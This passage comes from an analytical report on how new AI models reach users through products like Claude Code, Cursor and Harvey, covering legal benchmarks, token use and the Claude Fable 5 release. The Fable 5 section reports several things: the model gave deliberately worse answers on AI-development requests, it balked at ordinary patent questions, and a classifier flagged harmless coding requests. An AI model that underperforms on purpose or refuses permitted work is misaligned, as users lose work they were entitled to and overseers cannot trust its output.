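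Willison stressed in a September talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), that the two models were only incremental improvements on earlier ones. They were still enough to make the existing agents reliable for daily use. A product built in advance can therefore turn a modest gain in the model into a sudden change for users. His November post describes two later turning points, one in the summer with Claude Fable 5 and similar models, and one in the autumn in 3D modeling and game development.

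The GitHub study cannot show what caused the bends. It has no comparison group that missed a release, and publicity, falling prices or free time over the holidays could each have brought in users. The curves for individual agents help only a little. Claude Code's curve bends at all four points, and Cursor's turns up at the last. Copilot's is much smoother, although Copilot also offers Anthropic's models, so a better model alone may not be enough to produce a bend.

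Some of the rise after Claude Code's launch may also come from how use was measured, because an agent that signs its work by default reveals AI use that earlier tools left hidden. The curve also counts a project permanently from the first trace of an agent, even if the project tries it once and drops it. Among projects with agent files and at least ten later commits, 27% had no commit that an agent visibly helped to write. But the researchers think they missed more use than they wrongly counted, since both Claude Code and Codex let users turn off the signatures.

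Adoption was also uneven. When Cherny asked a couple of hundred founders at Y Combinator in 2026 whether AI wrote all their code, about half raised their hands. In the GitHub projects where agents visibly contributed, the median share of commits with an agent's help was 6.7%.

### What Anthropic's own team knew

A startup that follows Cherny's rule has to guess what the next model will do well, but Cherny was better placed to predict it. Before he began the prototype, he spent a month in post-training, the stage at which a company teaches an already trained language model how to behave and carry out tasks. He also knew that Anthropic planned to teach its models to code, then to use tools, then to operate computers. Wu told Willison that her team often meets the company's researchers to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do.

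The product team can also influence the answer. Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026), a report on a talk by Cherny, describes the Labs team's second task as finding products that produce the signals needed to improve the models. Anthropic chose a coding product partly because it would help the company train better coding models. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then spent most of 2025 on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, before coding agents "got good" in November. Outside companies have some influence too. Cognition sent Anthropic examples of Devin's work, though it could not decide what Anthropic trained for.

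Anthropic's third advantage is that it sets both the price of Claude Code and the price that rivals such as Cursor pay for the same models. Its staff can also experiment freely. Cherny said that some engineers use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a month, which a young company would have to buy from its supplier. Competition limits Anthropic's control over prices, and Willison's newsletter reported "a new price war" in September 2026. A startup benefits when suppliers cut their prices, but it cannot plan on those cuts.

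Cherny's bet on the direction of progress relied largely on inside knowledge, because he expected models to become good at coding while working for a company that was trying to make them good at it. He still had to guess the timing and the form of the product, and he was often wrong about both. Outsiders could also see roughly where the models were going, since Cursor's founders bet on AI programming in 2022 and Cognition bet on autonomous agents in early 2024.

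The difference matters most just before a release. Cognition had several days with Sonnet 4.5 to discover that its old scaffold no longer suited the model. Anthropic's product team can discuss a model's abilities with the people training it and write the new prompt before anyone outside has seen the model. Wu's team maintains a large set of evals so that a new model can be "a drop-in replacement". If a new model were suddenly much more capable, users would probably get it first through the lab's own product, and companies without early access would start testing it on release day, when their customers were already trying it.

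## Harvey: a legal company that discarded its own model and kept its workflows

Harvey sells an AI assistant to law firms and companies' legal departments. Winston Weinberg, a first-year litigator, and Gabe Pereyra, who had researched language models at Google and Meta, founded the company at the end of July 2022. Like Casetext, Harvey used GPT-4 long before the public could. It then built its own legal model with OpenAI, but general models soon outperformed it.

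Harvey's founders, who were roommates, began with GPT-3. They took landlord and tenant questions from Reddit and prompted the model to work through each one step by step. Attorneys would have sent 86 of 100 answers to a client unedited, according to OpenAI's customer profile *Harvey*. The founders emailed their work to OpenAI's general counsel. This led to a meeting with OpenAI's leaders on 4 July 2022 and an investment from its startup fund, Fortune (2025) reported.

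*Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, dates Harvey's first access to GPT-4 to six months before ChatGPT's launch. That would be about the end of May 2022, before the July meeting, so the date is probably wrong. Six months before GPT-4's release would be mid-September, when OpenAI also showed the model to Casetext.

Harvey's first major customer was Allen & Overy, a large London law firm that gave the product to 3,500 lawyers. Weinberg said in Sequoia Capital's *How AI Breakout Harvey is Transforming Legal Services, with CEO Winston Weinberg* that smaller firms and clients would trust a product that the most prestigious firms used. Large firms could also tolerate more mistakes, because several more senior people normally review a junior lawyer's draft before a client sees it, and they could check the model's drafts in the same way. Harvey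 could therefore sell its product before the model was reliable enough to work unchecked.

### The case-law model

Harvey wanted lawyers to be able to paste in a client's question and receive a thorough answer with a citation for every claim. It first tried retrieval and *fine-tuning* (training an existing model further on chosen examples), but neither was good enough. Weinberg said that retrieval could answer simple questions about an unfamiliar area of law, but that litigators doing research have the much harder task of "finding ammo for your argument".

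Harvey and OpenAI decided that general models reasoned well but had too little legal knowledge. They trained a custom version of GPT-4 on court decisions, first from Delaware and then from the whole United States, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. Attorneys at ten of the largest law firms compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. Weinberg said the custom model did not invent cases and that the cases it cited supported every sentence.

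The attorneys usually preferred the custom model because its answers were longer and more complete. They compared it with GPT-4 alone, so the trial did not show how much better the custom model was than GPT-4 with a good legal search engine, the combination that Casetext was selling.

Weinberg later criticized the idea that a model trained on every legal document could practice law. He compared it to expecting someone who had read every law school textbook to know how to do the job. ZenML's *Training Specialized Legal AI Models with Synthetic Data and KV Cache Compaction* (2026), a summary of a talk that year by Harvey and the AI infrastructure company Baseten, reports that Harvey found training a model on obscure cases did not make it as good with them as it was with Supreme Court cases. The speakers suspected that models understand famous cases well because so many people discuss them online.

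### Overtaken on its own test

In August 2024 Harvey published results from BigLaw Bench, a test based on the time entries in which lawyers record the work they bill. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) explains the grading. Lawyers write a list of criteria for each task and give each one points according to its importance. A response loses points for faults such as invented facts, irrelevant material or the wrong tone. The *answer score* is:

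(points earned − penalties) / total positive points available

If a model earns 16 of 20 possible points on a contract summary but loses two for inventing a clause, its score is 14/20, or 70%. Harvey describes this score as the share of lawyer-quality work that the model completes. A separate *source score* measures how many of the correct statements have an accurate source. For example, a response that has to give a $10 million termination fee should also show where the contract sets that fee.

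Harvey's own models had an answer score of 74%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024). Later that year, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did better than other general models but worse than Harvey's.

The lead lasted less than nine months. On 13 May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that seven general models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, now beat its original system when run in Harvey's software. Google (2025) reported a score of 85.02% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Harvey began offering models from Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Users could choose a model from a menu or have one selected automatically.

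Harvey's announcement did not mention retiring the case-law model. Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) reports the model's end and says the results pushed Harvey to stop presenting itself as a maker of legal models and focus on ready-made workflows. But case-law research, the work Harvey had built the model for, made up only 8.5% of the litigation tasks in BigLaw Bench, so a general model could win on the benchmark without being better at finding precedents.

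BigLaw Bench also leaves much legal work untested, because its core tasks do not require many stages of work. In June 2026, Harvey (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had scored 91.3% on it. The same model met every criterion on only 5.8% of the tasks in Harvey's newer Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests whole assignments.

Legora, a Stockholm-based competitor, skipped custom training and built its product on general models. It reached an estimated $100 million in ARR in April 2026, according to Asplund's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world*. Harvey had reached that figure eight months earlier. Legora's growth shows that a legal AI company could become large without its own model, but Harvey's model may still have helped Harvey win its first big customers. Some law firms now pay for both products and reassign licenses among lawyers between projects.

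In the OpenAI profile, Pereyra had advised founders to build "for where the models are going to be" and to choose problems hard enough that the next model would not solve them as a side effect. Harvey's own legal models met that standard only briefly before newer models could do the same work.

### Expand and collapse

Weinberg calls Harvey's approach to product design *expand and collapse*. To expand the product, Harvey chooses one valuable task and builds a workflow for it. Instructions for such tasks are rarely online, so the company hires lawyers who have done the work and asks them to write out the steps. Engineers connect model requests that follow those steps, and they fine-tune a model only if it cannot do a step well enough. Harvey needs fairly experienced lawyers to grade the results, because beginners often cannot tell whether the work is right.

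Harvey collapses the product by putting its separate workflows behind one interface. It sells licenses per user, so a tool that only securities lawyers can use is hard to sell to a whole firm. Lawyers may also not know what to ask when they see an empty text box.

Weinberg's example is a share purchase agreement, the contract by which a buyer acquires a company's shares. It contains *representations and warranties*, in which the seller states facts about the company, such as that nobody is suing it. The seller may owe the buyer money if they turn out to be false. Combining this example with Weinberg's general description of workflows, the process would go roughly like this:

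1. A lawyer uploads the agreement. Harvey recognizes what kind of document it is and offers suitable workflows, such as summarizing it or extracting the warranties.
2. The lawyer chooses to extract the warranties. The software finds related documents in the firm's files and in outside sources.
3. The model lists the warranties and cites the line of the contract that contains each one.
4. The software compares them with the usual terms in similar deals.
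5. The lawyer checks the list and decides what to negotiate.

The lawyer can still open a workflow separately but does not have to know that it exists, whereas users of the original CoCounsel had to learn which skills were available. Harvey's engineers also reuse common parts across workflows. Weinberg counted about 15 basic types of legal action that they can combine, including clause extraction and research into regulations.

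Errors compound in these workflows as they do in agents. Harvey calculates that three steps that each complete 80% of the work together complete only about half of it.

### What a stronger model replaces

Better models made some of Harvey's early techniques unnecessary. In 2022 the founders got good answers from GPT-3 by telling it which steps to take. OpenAI's o-series models, which began with o1, could plan many of the steps themselves. As in the coding cases, Harvey had already built software that needed a better model. The software could search securities filings, court decisions and a firm's own documents, but earlier models could not combine the results into a finished piece of work. Weinberg called that ability "the missing piece" and said that the o-series changed Harvey's plans for the next six months to a year.

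Citations are harder to classify. When Harvey asked general models for sources in 2024, they often invented page numbers or quotations, and their answers got worse. Weinberg said a company offering only citations would disappear as models improved. But even a perfect model needs access to the right documents, and lawyers need a quick way to check each reference.

A model also cannot learn private information by reasoning better. Deal lawyers often ask whether a term is "market", meaning usual for that kind of deal. The answer may depend on what one private equity firm normally accepts, what private equity firms accept in general, or what is common across all mergers. Much of this information is in confidential contracts, so the software has to find the right comparison without revealing one client's terms to another.

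Law firms handle thousands of client matters (separate cases or deals) and must often keep information about one from people working on another. In Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey’s Gabe Pereyra on Legal Agents + World Models* (2026), Pereyra warned that an agent working on a lawyer's computer might use files it should not see. Harvey's solution is to copy one matter to an isolated virtual machine, let the agent work there, and record which data it used. More capable agents need these limits at least as much, because they can search more files without supervision.

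Law firms also need models from several suppliers. Pereyra pointed out that OpenAI would not want its lawyers to send its confidential documents to Anthropic's models. Harvey therefore benefits from being able to switch models even when one is clearly the best.

These parts protect Harvey from better models, but customers can build some of them without Harvey. In April 2026 the law firm Freshfields agreed directly with Anthropic to give Claude to 5,700 employees and develop legal applications together. Two months later, Weinberg told Sourcery that Harvey's main competitors were the AI labs.

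Harvey's original product was a chat assistant. After coding agents improved in late 2025, the company kept its workflows but rebuilt much of its infrastructure so that similar agents could work on legal documents in the cloud. In June 2026, Pereyra described this as a transition of about six months in Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning*. Harvey could add a new model to its menu quickly, but needed much longer to build a product in which agents could do long legal tasks.

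### Revenue, tokens and regular use

Harvey's revenue grew quickly before and after that rebuild. The figures below come from Sacra, Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens*, Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026), and an earlier podcast episode by Ambrogi. Sacra estimated the first two revenue figures, and the later ones come from the company.

| Date | ARR | Customers |
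|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $50 million | Not given |
| April 2025 | $75 million | Not given |
| August 2025 | $100 million | Not given |
| January 2026 | Not given | More than 1,000 |
| June 2026 | About $300 million | About 2,000 |
| September 2026 | More than $400 million | More than 3,000 |

Average revenue per customer fell from about $150,000 in June to about $133,000 in September. The totals are rounded, but they suggest much of the summer's growth came from new, smaller customers rather than from existing ones paying more.

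Harvey's token use rose much faster than its revenue. Weinberg said it was one trillion in January 2026 and would probably be 12 or 13 trillion in June. He attributed the increase to the cloud agents. He also said that queries per user and the hours people spent in the product were both doubling every quarter, and that the share of monthly users active on an average day had risen from about 36% to between 51% and 52%.

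By a rough estimate, more frequent use contributed more to the 13-fold increase in tokens than longer agent runs did. The number of customers approximately doubled between January and June. If queries per user doubled every quarter, they rose about 3.2-fold in those five months. Together, these changes would multiply token use by about 6.3, so tokens per query would have had to double to explain the rest. This estimate assumes that the number of users grew as fast as the number of customers, and that the doubling in queries began in January.

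The total is still a poor measure of how much lawyers rely on Harvey. In May the company reported more than 100,000 users. Thirteen trillion tokens a month would average up to 130 million per user, or nearly 100 million words, far more than anyone could read. Agents process most of this text in the background. According to Pereyra, one request to draft a document can cost $20, and a review of 100,000 contracts can cost $20,000. A few large reviews can therefore raise the total more than thousands of lawyers asking short questions do.

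Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, writing for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession in April 2026, described a gap between the licenses law firms buy and how much lawyers use them. They cited an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that Harvey was available at major firms but "not heavily used yet". Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Harvey and had no obvious reason to understate its use. Roberts and Wilkins had not tried the product themselves.

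They suggested that most lawyers barely use Harvey while a smaller group depends on it. According to company data, between 75% and 85% of people who had adopted four or more of Harvey's product lines used it daily. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2025) reported that Pereyra had given a figure of almost 70% for a similar group in September 2025. Some of the difference between these users and others arises because people who already like a product are more likely to try four parts of it. Heavy users at law firms save 11 hours a week and others save four, according to Harvey's own data.

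The increase in daily use since January suggests that the gap has narrowed, but the measure divides daily users by monthly users, so it leaves out lawyers who have a license and never open Harvey. Those are the people Roberts and Wilkins were most concerned about.

Roberts and Wilkins also attributed the slow adoption to problems that a better model would not solve. Most law firms charge by the hour, so saving time can reduce their income. Junior lawyers may distrust a tool that makes mistakes, and they may also fear an accurate one. Weinberg told Sequoia Capital that even if models stopped improving at reasoning, AI could do much more legal work than it was doing then. He thought the main obstacles were evaluating the work, improving the process and collecting data.

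Pereyra said in June that most lawyers would change their routine only for something much better than what they were used to, and that this had begun in the previous six months. By then, GPT-4 had been public for more than three years. The lag between Harvey's product and its use was therefore very long for many lawyers, even though the company had GPT-4 before its release and had already signed large customers.

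### Training a model again

In August 2026 Harvey introduced Tenet, a legal model based on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model, meaning other companies can download it and train it further. Tenet was a research preview, and Harvey still needed more computing power to bring this research into its product, although The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reported that Harvey had stopped renting models.

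Harvey trained Tenet very differently from the case-law model. It gave Tenet about 1,750 practice assignments, each with a short request from an imaginary partner, a set of client files and a list of criteria written by experts. Tenet searched the files and wrote the documents, and another model graded them. Harvey used these grades for reinforcement learning, with a bonus for meeting every criterion. Training took two months on about 150 advanced chips and used no customer data.

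Tenet fully completed almost twice as many of the held-out tasks in the Legal Agent Benchmark as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. This implies it still did not fully complete about four in five tasks.

In a related experiment, Harvey and Baseten trained another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to review the documents in a merger. No standard system met more than 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 met 46.1% in a scaffold that let it assign parts of the review to other agents, but it assigned too little of the work. After further training, it met 60.1%. According to the summary of Harvey's talk with Baseten, general models similarly skipped documents that a junior lawyer would have had to read. The training taught GLM-5.2 a way of working, whereas Harvey had trained the 2024 model mainly to know more law.

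Cost was the other reason to return to training. Weinberg thought specialized models could match the best general ones on particular legal tasks for a hundredth of the price. Harvey achieved a smaller saving with a model trained to extract information from many documents, which cost about a tenth as much as the strongest alternatives and scored 12.1 points higher on citations. Pereyra told Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that open-weight models had made this kind of training worthwhile for the first time.

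Harvey's earlier experience still suggests that the advantage may not last long. Niko Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research, predicted in June that models would master the Legal Agent Benchmark within a year. If general models also become cheap enough, Tenet could become obsolete as quickly as Harvey's 2024 models did. But Harvey could use the same assignments and grading criteria to train Tenet's successor on a better open-weight model.

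## Claude Fable 5: a stronger model reaches waiting products in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Harvey, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which already had customers and let them choose between models, all offered it within three days. The release is the closest recent test of how fast a stronger model reaches people through products that are waiting for it. However, a month after the model became widely available, businesses still spent most of their Anthropic budgets on other models.

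### From a restricted model to a public one

Fable 5 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos class of models, a level above its Opus models. The first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. In June the company released one new model in two versions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 stayed restricted, while Fable 5 was open to paying customers. Fable 5 used *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When they detected one about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

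Anthropic expected users to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So in June, except on the blocked subjects, the public got a model roughly as capable as the one a few organizations had been using for two months.

The size of the jump depends on the measure. The scores below come from LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026), Cursor's *Claude Fable 5*, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), and Harvey.

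| Test | Fable 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3% | 58.6% (GPT-5.5) |
| CursorBench (coding in Cursor) | 72.9% | About 65% (previous best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 53% | Under 46% (next best) |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 40 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| BigLaw Bench (legal tasks) | 93.4% | 91.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 161 | 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |

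On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 failed less than half as often as GPT-5.5. Existing Claude users gained less than this suggests if Opus 4.8 had already passed GPT-5.5 on the test. Fable 5's lead on the combined index was much smaller, at two points. According to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two points are about seven weeks of progress.

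Anthropic said the model's lead grew with the length and complexity of the task. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, asked Opus and later Fable 5 to build a rocket in a space-flight simulator and land it on the moon. Schmidt told Anthropic that Opus ran for more than 12 hours without success, while Fable 5 first flew a mission to collect data and landed within a couple of hours.

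The gain in legal work was smaller and less consistent. Harvey's lawyers found Fable 5 strong at drafting and at reviewing the other side's contract changes, but its results on multi-step tax calculations were mixed.

### Available the same day, with conditions

Harvey announced Fable 5 and published test scores on the model's release day, but customers had to ask their account team to turn it on. Harvey (2026) warned that Anthropic would keep customers' inputs, outputs and documents, generally for 30 days, and might review them for safety reasons. All processing would take place in the United States. These terms differed from what Harvey had promised in its existing contracts.

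Harvey was just as quick with other models in 2026:

| Model | Public release | Harvey's announcement | Access in Harvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 5 February | US and EU within days, Australia later |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 June | On request |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 30 June | US within days, EU and Australia later |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July, after a limited preview | 9 July | US from that week, EU and Australia later |
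| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 July | US from that week, EU and Australia later |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September | On request |

An announcement can come several days before customers can use the model. Harvey (2026) had tested Opus 4.6 before its release but promised it to clients only "in the coming days". When it announced Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Harvey gave no dates for Europe and Australia. By the time of its Opus 5 notice, this order had become routine. American law firms therefore waited zero to a few days after a model's release to use it in Harvey, and many others waited longer.

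GPT-5.6 Sol's release had an extra stage, in which OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 organizations approved by the White House, according to a column by the law firm Steptoe. Other companies could not apply to join them, so they had to wait even if their products were ready.

Coding tools added Fable 5 about as quickly as Harvey did. GitHub (2026) began a gradual rollout in Copilot on 9 June. The model was off by default for business customers, so an administrator had to enable it and accept the data terms for the whole organization. Copilot also received the next three Anthropic models on the dates in the table, according to GitHub's notices for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

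Cursor asked each user to accept the data terms before selecting Fable 5. Some users then had trouble finding it in the menu. One user complained that agents working in parallel almost always failed partway through and that Cursor charged for the failed runs.

### What 13.3% means for a lawyer

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). Like the assignments Harvey used to train Tenet, each task consists of a short instruction, about 50 words on average, and a folder of client documents. The agent has to work out which files matter and write the requested document.

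One task concerns the fictional sale of a software company for $458 million. Some of its contracts have change-of-control provisions, which give the other party certain rights if the company gets a new owner. The agent must find these provisions among eight important contracts and other files, judge the risk to the deal, and write a memo for the company's board. Experts wrote 57 pass-or-fail criteria for the memo, covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents. For example, the memo must point out that one license stops being exclusive after the sale and add up the total financial exposure.

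The agent completes the task only if it meets all 57 criteria. Harvey calls this *all-pass grading*. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because a missed risk could change the deal's price or emerge after it closes.

On this measure, Harvey reported 10.4% for Opus 4.8, 13.3% for Fable 5 and 11.7% for Opus 5. Fable 5's lead of about three percentage points over Opus 4.8, the model before it, may be partly luck. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) describes the private test set as 120 tasks, with scores averaged over two AI judges. If Harvey used the same set, Fable 5 completed 16 tasks and Opus 4.8 an average of 12.5. With 120 tasks, a score of 13.3% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is about as large as the lead.

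An outside test found a larger gain. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports these results for 120 private tasks in a simpler scaffold:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every criterion met | 7.5% | 14.2% |
| Individual criteria met | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| Cost per task | $8.20 | $18.90 |
| Time per task | 18.5 minutes | 16.9 minutes |

LAB has about 60 criteria per task, so a document by Opus 4.8 would miss about five on average and one by Fable 5 about four. If Fable 5 had an independent 93.6% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete only 0.936⁶⁰, or about 2%, of the tasks. It actually completes 14.2%, which means that its misses are concentrated in some of the tasks. Under the same assumption of independence, a model would have to meet nearly 99% of the criteria to complete half the tasks.

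A lawyer cannot tell in advance which 14% of documents will be complete, so someone still has to check all of them, though the new model reduced the number of corrections. All-pass grading can make the models look less useful than they are, because fixing four points in a long memo may take much less time than writing the memo. One of Anthropic's early customers said that its lawyers, in blind review, found Fable 5's contract edits as good as or better than those of the model the customer was already using every time. Fable 5 was probably a noticeable improvement for lawyers, but it did not make a new kind of service possible as GPT-4 had in 2023.

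Fable's lead in law did not last. In November, Vals AI ran 44 models on a corrected version of the test, whose scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.08%. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5.0% of tasks at $19.37 per task, while Meta's Muse Ember completed 25% at 12 cents per task. A company that can switch suppliers would benefit from such a change if it noticed it.

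### Obstacles after the release

For law firms, Anthropic's 30-day data retention was a more serious obstacle than the model's ability. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 launch* predicted that it would be "a giant no on client work", and reported that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 for similar reasons. Anthropic wanted the data to detect attempts to get around its safeguards. By 1 September, 84 days after the release, eligible Harvey customers could use Fable models without retention under a temporary exemption, according to Harvey's Fable 5.1 notice. Anthropic was preparing a permanent arrangement in which Harvey or the customer would store the data. Harvey could not have removed this delay by improving its software, because Anthropic had set the condition.

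The classifiers interfered more with some jobs than with others. Anthropic's early data showed them intervening in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 handed Opus 4.8 about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, but only one of the 120 tasks in the same firm's legal test. However, a Steptoe lawyer found that the model balked at ordinary patent questions when the patents covered medicines. After updating the biology classifier in August, Anthropic still advised against using Fable models for professional biology research.

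The safeguards also created more work for developers. Through the API, a blocked request returned only a refusal unless the developer had set up another model to take over. Cursor automatically passed such requests to Opus and charged Opus prices for that part of the work. One user objected that they would rather stop than unknowingly continue with a different model.

Anthropic had added another restriction that users would not see. Fable 5 gave worse answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers found this in the model's 319-page safety document and protested within hours.

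On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the order was prompted by Amazon researchers getting Fable 5 to provide information on carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed involved minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

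The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the interruption down, since the dates give 19 days. Copilot had the model back on 1 July, as a GitHub post reproduced by traeai (2026) shows. Cursor users also got it back soon after Anthropic restored it, according to the forum thread *Will Fable 5 be returning in Cursor?*

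The products were again ready for Fable 5 as soon as it returned. During the interruption, their customers could continue with Opus 4.8, so a model selector is useful when a model becomes unavailable as well as when a new one is released. But Fable 5 now had an additional classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Customers who had tested the model in June had to check whether it still suited their work.

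The rules also changed for Anthropic's subscribers. The company did not know whether it had enough computing capacity, so it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge by use. The shutdown took up most of those two weeks. Anthropic extended the offer, then decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans from 20 July, for up to half of a user's weekly limit. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay by use.

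In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributed this partial reversal to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall limits fell by a third on the same day, according to The Decoder, so subscribers could use only about a third of their earlier allowance on Fable 5. These rules still largely applied to the newer Fable models after Fable 5.2 came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

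Price mattered most for small jobs. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice what Opus 5 would cost in July. A Cursor user paid $1.72 to fix a tiny bug and estimated that Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, would have fixed it for 13 cents. In the legal test, one fully completed task cost about $133 with Fable 5, counting the failed attempts, and about $109 with Opus 4.8. A law firm might pay the difference to save a few minutes of a lawyer's time, but a company with thousands of routine requests would not.

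### Six percent of tokens

A widely repeated figure for Fable 5's slow start comes from Ramp, a finance software company that can see what its customers spend on AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that over the preceding month Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Fortune (2026) put the share of spending at 11% two months after the release, which seems to be the same figure. Ramp describes the same period as one month in, which makes sense if it counts from the model's return on 1 July.

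The two percentages imply that an average Fable 5 token cost about twice as much as an average token from Anthropic's other models. Ramp took the data from a product that companies use to manage their token spending. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, warned that these companies were somewhat more technical than Ramp's usual sample, so Fable 5's share among American businesses in general was probably lower.

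Willison (2026) quotes another Ramp breakdown, in which Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of Anthropic spending in July and Opus 4.8 for 28.0%. The shares of the ten models listed add up to only 63%. If Ramp could not assign the rest to a model, Fable 5's share of the assigned spending was about 13%, close to the other estimate.

Kharazian concluded that Fable 5 had reached a limit on what businesses would pay for better performance, but the data cannot separate the effect of price from that of other obstacles. Many companies also had to approve new data terms and turn the model on, and Opus 5 arrived before the end of July. One would also expect a low share of tokens if people use the model as Schmidt does at Cursor. His team gives routine work to lighter models and saves Fable 5 for the hardest 1% of problems, where even a small number of tokens may be very valuable.

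OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, spread much faster. It already accounted for 25% of the OpenAI tokens businesses bought and 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models. It cost $5 and $30 per million tokens, about half as much as Fable 5. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic sold a strong, cheaper Opus model alongside Fable, while Sol was OpenAI's main model. But Sol's figures suggest businesses can move a large part of their work to a new model within weeks if the price and terms suit them.

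By September some companies had set defaults that steered employees away from the most expensive models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The combined token share of Opus, Fable and Sol had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. Defaults can also bring a new model to users much faster once their organization has accepted the terms for its predecessor. Harvey customers who had opted in to Fable 5 received Fable 5.1 without opting in again, and Anthropic's business customers who had enabled any Fable model got Fable 5.2 after seven days unless an administrator objected.

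Much of the jump probably reached ordinary users through Opus 5, released 45 days after Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 60 for Fable 5, and cost $2.03 per task instead of $2.75, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In Cursor's tests, it scored within a point of Fable 5 at less than half the cost. It also had no 30-day retention requirement and answered biology questions without handing them to another model. Users who could not or would not use Fable 5 therefore waited about six weeks for similar performance, even though their products had offered Fable 5 on its first day.

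As with earlier releases, developers had to remove some old instructions. Anthropic advised them to delete those that told the model to verify its work, because these instructions made Opus 5 check too much.

### Anthropic pauses general releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. As a separate experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop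 the next one. Amodei wants the industry as a whole to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

A pause in training could make the next public step smaller by slowing improvement, while a pause in release could make it larger by letting improvements accumulate inside the company, as they did between Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June. If progress continued privately at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a model held back for six months would be seven points ahead of the public one when it came out, compared with Fable 5's two-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro. The public would see a seven-point jump only if rival companies released no similar models in the meantime.

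## How fast ordinary applications change models

Cursor, Devin, Bolt and Harvey are well known because they succeeded, and they may change models faster than most software. Records from a marketplace for model access and public code on GitHub cover far more applications. Their findings seem to conflict, because marketplace customers moved to new models within weeks, while most GitHub projects that stopped using a retired model did so only after its supplier had switched it off.

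### New models on OpenRouter

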